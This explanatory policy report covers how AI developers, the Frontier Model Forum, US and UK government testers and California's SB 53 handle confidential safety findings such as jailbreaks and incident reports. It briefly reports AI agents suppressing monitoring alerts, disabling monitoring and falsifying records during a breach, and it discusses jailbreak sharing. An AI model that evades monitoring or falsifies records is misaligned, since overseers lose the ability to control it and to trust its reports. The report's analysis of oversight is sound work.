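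Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment based on broader and deeper access. This should provide the first test of that hope early in 2027, although they have not settled the details.

### The dismissed safety researchers

In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers deny the accusation. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, but the station gives no reason for the dismissals. It reports that the three later said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators.

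One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing can succeed only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September wording "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he saw first-hand how outside investigators work at OpenAI. He objects to granting access claim by claim at all.

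An outsider can't judge the accusation without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. OpenAI still named METR as an assessor a few weeks after the dispute. Whoever is right, employees on an approved list will have heard that colleagues lost their jobs over an alleged disclosure to an evaluator, so some will say less.

A technical contact is in a particularly awkward position, because passing confidential information to the evaluator is part of the job. In another invented case, an investigation covers what a group of agents did but not how OpenAI trained them. The evaluator asks why the agents write in a strange shorthand, and the contact can't answer fully without discussing the training. The contact can give a misleadingly incomplete answer, stop to ask a lawyer, or explain and hope that nobody objects. A list of approved people does not help,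 because the contact is already on it.

OpenAI's rules for whistleblowers may not help either. In its published account of them, OpenAI says employees have the right to report to government agencies and names four, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. It prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns and runs an anonymous line for them, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate heading for AI safety concerns. But METR and Apollo are not government agencies, and an employee who answers an assessor's question may not think of it as raising a concern.

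A rule based mainly on topics would be better. Any employee could discuss the agreed claims with an assessor, except for topics on a short written list, such as customer data and legal advice. An employee who was unsure could ask a named person and get an answer within a day, and OpenAI would promise not to punish honest mistakes about what was excluded. The engineer in the first example could then mention the monitor without being on a list, and the contact in the second could check whether training was excluded.

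OpenAI would give up some control. Assessors would talk to more employees and take up more staff time, and some employees would accidentally reveal secrets unrelated to the claims. But the assessors need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before they can publish what an employee tells them, and OpenAI can then request redactions. Given these protections, the approved list does little to keep secrets out of the published report and mainly limits what the assessors themselves learn.

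## Sharing between rival developers through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI restricts which of its employees an outside assessor may talk to, but it has signed an agreement on exchanging information with its competitors about dangerous weaknesses in AI models. The agreement runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, and all six companies had signed by March 2025.

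### What the members agreed

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information for exchange among members only. Information in each category can also be commercially valuable to a rival.

| Category | What it covers | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways past a model's safeguards | Where the source's product is weak |
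| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate models, how they do it, and the technical traces they leave | Something about the source's users and defences |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting without human control | How advanced an unreleased model is |

Before the agreement, the Forum had notified researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Sharing these had little downside because they were public documents. The agreement also lets members exchange material they would never publish.

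In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use questions about biology and hacking. A collection of jailbreaks is especially useful because a developer can test a new model against all of them before release.

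The Forum gave no figures for how many findings each member shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many findings led to fixes. It could publish totals without helping attackers, and outsiders could then judge whether members share a lot or only a token amount.

The agreement is not public, but in May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a summary of nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. Recipients may, for example, improve their safeguards, test their models, look for weaknesses in their own systems, and generate training data that corrects known safety gaps. The summary leaves out the exact limits on use, the penalty for breaking them, and who would investigate a breach. It also does not cover how soon members should share a finding, whether recipients learn where it came from, or whether they may pass it to contractors, which a TLP label would specify.

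Limits on how developers use shared information are easiest to follow for a jailbreak, which has few uses besides attack and defence, and harder to follow for capabilities of concern. An executive who learns that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at hacking may speed up a competing product, and nobody could prove that the shared information was the reason.

### Competition law and other reasons for silence

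American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, so lawyers worry when competitors exchange confidential information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (October 2026) describes a 2014 statement in which the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

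A jailbreak fits that description well. A discussion of what an unreleased model can do fits it less well, because it can easily turn to when the model should be released. An agreement to slow down development together would be even harder to defend.

Enforcers have been sceptical of calls for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the two to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

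There is less formal guidance than these statements suggest. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Antitrust enforcers asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance. Even good guidance would not stop private parties from suing.

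It is uncertain what competition law allows rival developers to share, but the uncertainty is smallest for technical flaws, which are also the findings rivals most need. Competition law would be a weak excuse for withholding a working jailbreak from other developers.

Other risks remain even if the exchange is clearly lawful. A detailed account of a jailbreak may reveal how a company arranges its filters, which could be a trade secret. It also documents that the company knew about the flaw, which a customer could later use in court. If the account leaks, competitors can use it in their sales pitches. A company that stays silent avoids these risks and can still receive what others send.

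### An exchange in numbers

Suppose developers A and B have each found a different jailbreak that works on both their models. A developer gains 5 points by learning the other's jailbreak and loses 2 points in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment by sharing its own.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

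Whatever B does, A is 2 points better off withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 3 points if both had shared.

Reciprocity can make sharing worthwhile for rival developers who expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each developer shares until the other withholds, then stops for good. Withholding brings 5 points once and nothing afterwards, while sharing brings 3 points every time. If there is a 40% chance of another exchange after each one, sharing is worth an average of 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points in total, the same as withholding. Above 40%, sharing is worth more.

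Sharing through the Forum only works if each developer can tell when another is withholding findings. But a developer can't see a jailbreak that its rival found and didn't share, and a rival that sends only its least interesting findings will look cooperative.

Anonymous submission reduces what a developer loses by sharing. If embarrassment accounts for half of that loss, the loss falls to 1 point and each developer gets 4 when both share. A developer that withholds while the other shares still gets 5, so the incentive to withhold is smaller but remains. Anonymity also weakens reciprocity, because developers don't know whom to stop helping. In a group of six, the technical details might still reveal the source.

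A neutral intermediary could hold both jailbreaks and release them only once it had received one from each developer. A developer that withheld its jailbreak would then get nothing, so each would have a reason to share even if the two never dealt with each other again. The intermediary could also remove the developers' names while keeping a private record of who contributes, and reject worthless submissions.

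Under this arrangement, a model may stay vulnerable to an attack that the intermediary already knows about. That might be tolerable for a minor flaw, but if the jailbreak produced useful instructions for a biological weapon, the intermediary should warn everyone immediately, whether or not they had contributed. The Forum is well placed to act as an intermediary, but it is unclear from its published accounts whether it sets any such conditions.

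Companies may also share more than the example suggests, because if criminals use B's model in a serious attack, customers and lawmakers may turn against A as well. If B's repair is worth 3 points to A for that reason, A gains by sharing even if B never shares anything in return. Companies may therefore share the most alarming flaws fairly readily and keep more of the ordinary ones to themselves.

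Rivals could also look for flaws in each other's models directly, without waiting for the other to volunteer findings. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes talks in September 2026 on a binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. The tests would not cover internal models, though, and an internal model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

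Another possibility is a body with power over its members. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine its members. With similar powers, the new body could punish a member for hiding a serious flaw, but it would first have to find out.

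### Copying a model through its answers

The best-known exchange between members concerns a threat to their business as well as to safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It has many legitimate uses, but the three companies object when Chinese competitors distill their models on a large scale, in breach of the three companies' terms of service.

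Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the safety argument to a congressional subcommittee in June. He argued that a copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use it for hacking with no filter to block them. He also warned that foreign governments could use copied abilities against the United States.

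This is a serious argument, but he overstated it by claiming that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also tackled distillation. For example, a hospital that fixes its booking software is safer no matter which model an attacker uses.

The commercial interest is just as clear. A company that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it and can sell the result more cheaply. The three companies would want to stop that even if every copy had excellent safeguards. The exchange probably protects both safety and profits, and the public evidence can't show which mattered more to the companies. The safety motive would be easier to believe if members warned one another just as quickly about problems that threaten their profits less, which is another reason to publish totals by category.

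Sharing information about distillation is also legally more awkward than sharing information about jailbreaks, because the suspected copier is a user of the service, possibly a paying one, and the 2014 statement did not cover information about customers. The companies would face less legal risk if they shared only technical traces, such as patterns of automated requests, and each decided separately whom to block. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, declined to comment on this exchange but said information-sharing among AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor". Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

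### Sharing, reporting and responding

Sharing between competitors can't replace the work of a regulator or a repair team, and the Forum's May 2026 brief treats the three as separate jobs. The last row of this table applies them to the hypothetical case where criminals use a jailbreak to attack hospitals' booking software.

| | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory incident reporting | Incident response |
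|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, preferably before any harm | After a defined kind of event, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | From the company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Recipients | Other developers, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams, affected parties and any outside help |
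| Hospital example | A rival learns the jailbreak and tests its own model | A regulator learns that hospitals are under attack | Hospitals learn which commands to search for |

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would trigger a duty to report whenever a company takes part in an exchange, because companies would then share less. That is a fair concern, especially for near misses. But a company might also tell its competitors about an incident and think it has done its duty. A law can avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on the event, whether or not the company has told anyone else. The Forum also points out that an authority that receives reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

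### Sector centres and the missing one for AI

Computer security has a longer tradition of sharing between competitors. Many industries run an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies such as banks or water suppliers exchange warnings about attacks. ISACs mostly serve organisations that have to defend themselves. The Forum's members make the models, so they may have to admit to flaws in products they sell, which is more embarrassing than reporting an outside attack.

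The ISACs are long established, but their legal footing is less secure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that a 2015 law underpinning much of this sharing expires in December 2026. Congress had already extended it for short periods, according to FDD (2026). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that a new federal council for discussing threats lacks the liability protections that let executives talk candidly about incidents under its predecessor.

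The White House called for an ISAC for AI in July 2025. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said the proposal was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. No launch had been reported by mid-November. (A separate organisation that also calls itself the AI-ISAC announced its own launch in October 2025.)

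Some existing groups would rather handle this sharing themselves than leave it to a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the established centres, and Meserole urged Congress to strengthen current channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating new ones. Existing channels have an advantage because trust takes time to build, but IT-ISAC and the Forum could both lose influence to a new centre, and the Forum's channel currently reaches only six companies.

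The government launched a related clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it collects software vulnerabilities found by AI models, confirms them, removes duplicates and helps deliver fixes to the organisations that need them. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that AI companies, utilities and banks will use it. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in other software, so jailbreaks, which are flaws in the AI model itself, still have to be shared another way.

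### Companies outside the exchange

Developers such as xAI and DeepSeek are not members of the Forum. If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on their models, the agreement gives them no right to a warning. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Until that sharing begins, members have an advantage that regulators might question, because they get warnings that make their products safer and competitors don't. Sharing with Chinese developers is harder because members suspect some of them of copying, and export rules may limit what an American company can send. But people who use those developers' models are exposed to the same attacks.

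A warning sent to Meta through the Forum doesn't fix the copies of its open-weight models that other companies have downloaded. Each of those companies has to add its own filter, and Meta may not know which companies to warn. A public notice with instructions for the filter would reach more of them than a private exchange, but attackers would read it too.

Smaller deployers, such as a clinic with an AI booking assistant, need to know whether to install an update or switch the assistant off, but rarely need the jailbreak itself. Existing centres already reach some of these deployers. In September 2026, for example, the Center for Internet Security (2026) began a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to see how AI could improve those governments' cyber defences.

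In November the Forum published a draft scale that could make such warnings easier to send. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a scale that scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. These scores combine into a rating from low to critical, which a developer could publish without revealing how the jailbreak works. The draft covers only hacking. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime. Even a finished scale would help a clinic only if someone sent it the rating, and the members' agreement does not extend to clinics.

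## Government testers in the United States and Britain

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another that a model gives dangerous answers, but they often can't tell whether an answer matches a method that a foreign state is already using, because much of the evidence is classified. Government testers can draw on that evidence, and in the United States and Britain, developers let them examine models before release under voluntary agreements. A single finding can therefore contain both the developer's secrets and the government's.

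### What American testers receive

On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

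Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, for example, would otherwise prevent testers from measuring how much information the model can provide about them. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can compare the model's answers with secret information about real weapons or attacks. The results may then be classified too, since a list of the answers marked correct could reveal what the government knows.

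The announcement summarises the agreements without giving their text. It leaves open whether testers receive full transcripts, how long they may keep them, and whether a developer can refuse a request. Transcripts matter a great deal when the model is an agent. In América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press (AP) report, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may think the agent did well and miss an enormous mistake it made along the way.

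CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported in October that President Trump had told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is still part of the Commerce Department. According to an AP report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. In May it had no permanent legal standing, and bills to change that had not passed.

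### Where a result goes after the test

If CAISI found that an unreleased model could shut down the pumps at a water utility once its filters were off, the developer would need to know before release. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements", which implies that developers receive at least part of the results. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of the report.

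It is less clear what a developer receives when the result is classified. CAISI might tell the developer that its model endangers water utilities but not which of the model's plans matched a secret weakness in real pumps. Engineers without security clearance could add a filter but couldn't judge whether it blocked those plans, so CAISI would have to test the model again.

Other agencies can learn of the result through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that the centre convenes. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Those who take part will see at least some of the evidence. The announcement doesn't specify whether the other members get the transcripts or only a summary, or what they may tell colleagues in their own agencies.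 An expert on water systems has an obvious use for the pump finding, but an official who buys AI models for the same agency doesn't need it and could use it in negotiations with the developer.

It has become harder to trace how the centre's findings reach allied institutes. When the centre signed its first agreements in 2024, it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback in close collaboration with Britain's AI Security Institute. Later that year, the two institutes published joint tests of a model from each company. The May 2026 announcement mentions no ally. No published term entitles Britain to a warning, even though British operators may use the same pumps.

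The centre used to publish some of its results. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told it to take down the May announcement, the fullest public account of the agreements. A White House spokeswoman replied that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

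Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still described publication as halted. The public might therefore learn about the pumps only if the developer mentioned them. The developer's account could be accurate, but readers would have no government report to compare it with.

### How the British institute handles results

In February 2024, the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would give developers feedback on their models and publish selected parts of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said that it was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and would leave release decisions to the developer.

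The British institute has varied in how much it publishes. In May 2024, it reported that basic attacks got past the safeguards of all five models it had tested, but it gave the models colour names and didn't identify their developers. This probably made it easier to keep developers' cooperation, but the report was of little use to a business choosing between the five. Later that year, the institute named the models it tested jointly with the Americans, which were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

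Developers get much more detail. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes and others to further training of its filters. The testers had used non-public information about how those safeguards worked, so OpenAI and the institute both had good reason to keep the reports private.

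The two governments state similar aims and both withhold the most useful details, but the American centre has stopped publishing even the less sensitive parts. Readers of a British report at least know that a test took place and what the institute chose to conclude from it, though not whether a missing result was dangerous or merely confidential.

### Which government sees a model first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this existing policy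 for "every new frontier model".

Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. His statement fits the official's account if American testers had already finished testing Astra, but neither statement gives the order of the tests.

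A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others played down its effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle AI's risks alone.

The American reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because every additional organisation with a copy is another place it could leak from. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and waiting leaves them less time to repair it. The June executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before release. If American testers used 25 of those days, the British would have five and would be rushed, much as they were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

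Testing in sequence also weakens the second opinion. Two institutes that work at the same time can compare results and find each other's mistakes while the developer can still change the model. If the second institute starts just before release, a disagreement comes too late to be much use.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. This allows developers to share their models with Britain but does not require them to, and it does not give Britain the results of American tests.

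### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order created a separate review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency, design a test to identify these models. The NSA's director decides which ones count as a "covered frontier model". In PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House describes the process as voluntary and denies overseeing all new models.

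The voluntary framework, a separate document, is supposed to contain most of an access rule. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure when the government gets access to a model, as well as the "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive a model early. According to Axios, the order classifies the test and its threshold but not the framework.

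Officials went over the framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. A small developer therefore can't tell whether its next model will need a review, which could put it at a disadvantage to the firms at the meeting.

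Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department as defendants. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*, said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But the law only requires agencies to give records to those who request them, unless a specific exemption applies.

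More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also called for publication, in a letter that Semafor reported in September. That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the group and the government. On 30 October, the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small news blog, summarises the government's letter and its list of the records.

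| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; the exemption for internal deliberations and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The exemption for internal deliberations and privileged advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

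The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Its case looks strongest for the emails, because it says it derived the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists. The draft order also fits its exemption well, since officials need to take legal advice in private.

Withholding the entire framework is harder to justify. Revealing how the NSA identifies a dangerous model could help an enemy, but revealing how long testers keep a developer's data, or whether they may tell another agency about it, probably could not. The exemption for deliberations mainly protects advice given before a decision, but the framework was a finished document that officials had already discussed with companies.

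In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch is choosing which customers get access to powerful models. The government's description of the 28 records partly supports this, at least for access before release. Allen also says the process lacks any legal authority. That conclusion is too strong because the documents are secret, but the only record the government cited on its authority is the draft, written nine days before the president signed the order.

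Protect Democracy has a remedy that private evaluators lack when a developer redacts their reports, because a federal judge can privately read the pages the government withheld and order it to release some of them. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### Reporting to a White House office

Two former officials told AP, in a report published on 8 November, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

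The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy, and had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and much-needed money. AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding. But an informal arrangement makes that hard to rule out, because it may leave no record of who saw a draft or asked for a change.

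In April 2026, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, within days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Testers who saw this may hesitate to defend an unwelcome result, even if no one orders them to change it.

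### Whether a government should be the trusted reader

A government is well qualified to read the evidence that a developer can't publish. Its testers can hold clearances and work with people who know how real attackers operate. A private biosecurity expert may recognise that a model's answer about a pathogen is correct, while an intelligence analyst may know that a particular group has been looking for that answer. A government can also use a finding immediately to protect its own networks, and elected officials can ask what it did with the finding.

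The centre doesn't depend on the companies it tests for payment or free usage, though it does depend on their cooperation while testing is voluntary. Developers have their own reasons to want a strong centre. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps partly because the company would rather deal with technical staff than with an intelligence agency.

The main difficulty is that the government has other uses for what it learns. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and the two went to court. The NSA, whose director decides which models need the new review, is part of the Pentagon. Even if a finding that Anthropic's model is dangerous were correct, the company could reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon would use it in the dispute. An intelligence agency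 may also prefer to exploit a software flaw that a model finds rather than tell the people who could fix it.

The administration has also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If test results can lead to restrictions like that, a developer has less reason to volunteer its worst evidence. The British institute has chosen not to act as a regulator, which avoids some of this problem but leaves it with little power if a developer ignores a warning. Duties to report incidents can make a company disclose certain events, but they don't replace frank conversations about a model that hasn't yet caused an incident.

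Leaks are a more ordinary risk, but a serious one when the model has no safeguards. Under a need-to-know rule, most of the TRAINS experts could work from a summary, and only the testers would use the model itself.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) concedes that classified testing stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but she objects to the lack of outside checks. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

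The government could answer much of this without releasing dangerous details. For each test, the centre could publish the model's name, the dates, whether the safeguards were on, its overall conclusion and whether the developer fixed any problems found. It could delay the notice until after release, and omit the conclusion if that would help an attacker. Congress and an inspector with clearance could read the full report and a record of any changes that officials outside the centre requested. The White House would lose some control over what the public hears, and a developer might have to explain why it released a model with a known weakness.

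## Incident reports filed with governments

American and British testers see only what developers agree to show them, but incident-reporting laws require companies to file a report after certain events. These reports go to a small group of officials, and the public may learn little more than how many were filed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

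### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists four events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.
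- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

Only the fourth heading can apply when nobody was harmed, so the law does not cover most of what went wrong in 2026. For example, an agent that files a form on the wrong website or reads private data on a government server has injured no one. The July breach of Hugging Face might qualify, but only if the agents' falsified records were an attempt to defeat OpenAI's own controls and showed a higher catastrophic risk.

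According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deception, OpenAI may have had to file a report with the government. These reports are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether it did.

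### What happens to a California report

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A developer could meet the deadline with a one-paragraph report. The office's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The law does not require transcripts or logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so the office may never receive further details.

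Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, though the office has to review only the developers' reports. Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can give the Attorney General evidence of a serious danger or a breach of the law, and the developer must not retaliate against them. The state may therefore learn of an incident that a company has not reported.

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists have no right to them under that law. The office must also restrict "any reports related to internal use" of models to staff with a specific need to know. That wording seems to cover reports of incidents involving internal models and the regular risk summaries that large developers send the office. It does not clearly cover reports of incidents involving products already on sale.

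The office or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The developer has no veto, which makes this arrangement much firmer than most that private evaluators have negotiated.

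Developers themselves redact the documents that the law requires them to publish, such as their safety frameworks. They describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. For incident reports, the state decides what the public sees. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would endanger the same interests. The California Office of Emergency Services' register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due that day.

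Anonymity will be hard to achieve with so few developers. Readers would know that a line such as "one loss of control in July, during internal testing" referred to OpenAI. The office could avoid this by publishing only annual totals, but then readers would not learn which safeguards failed.

Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the office that receives the reports order a developer to hand over its logs, so a dispute about missing details may also go to the Attorney General.

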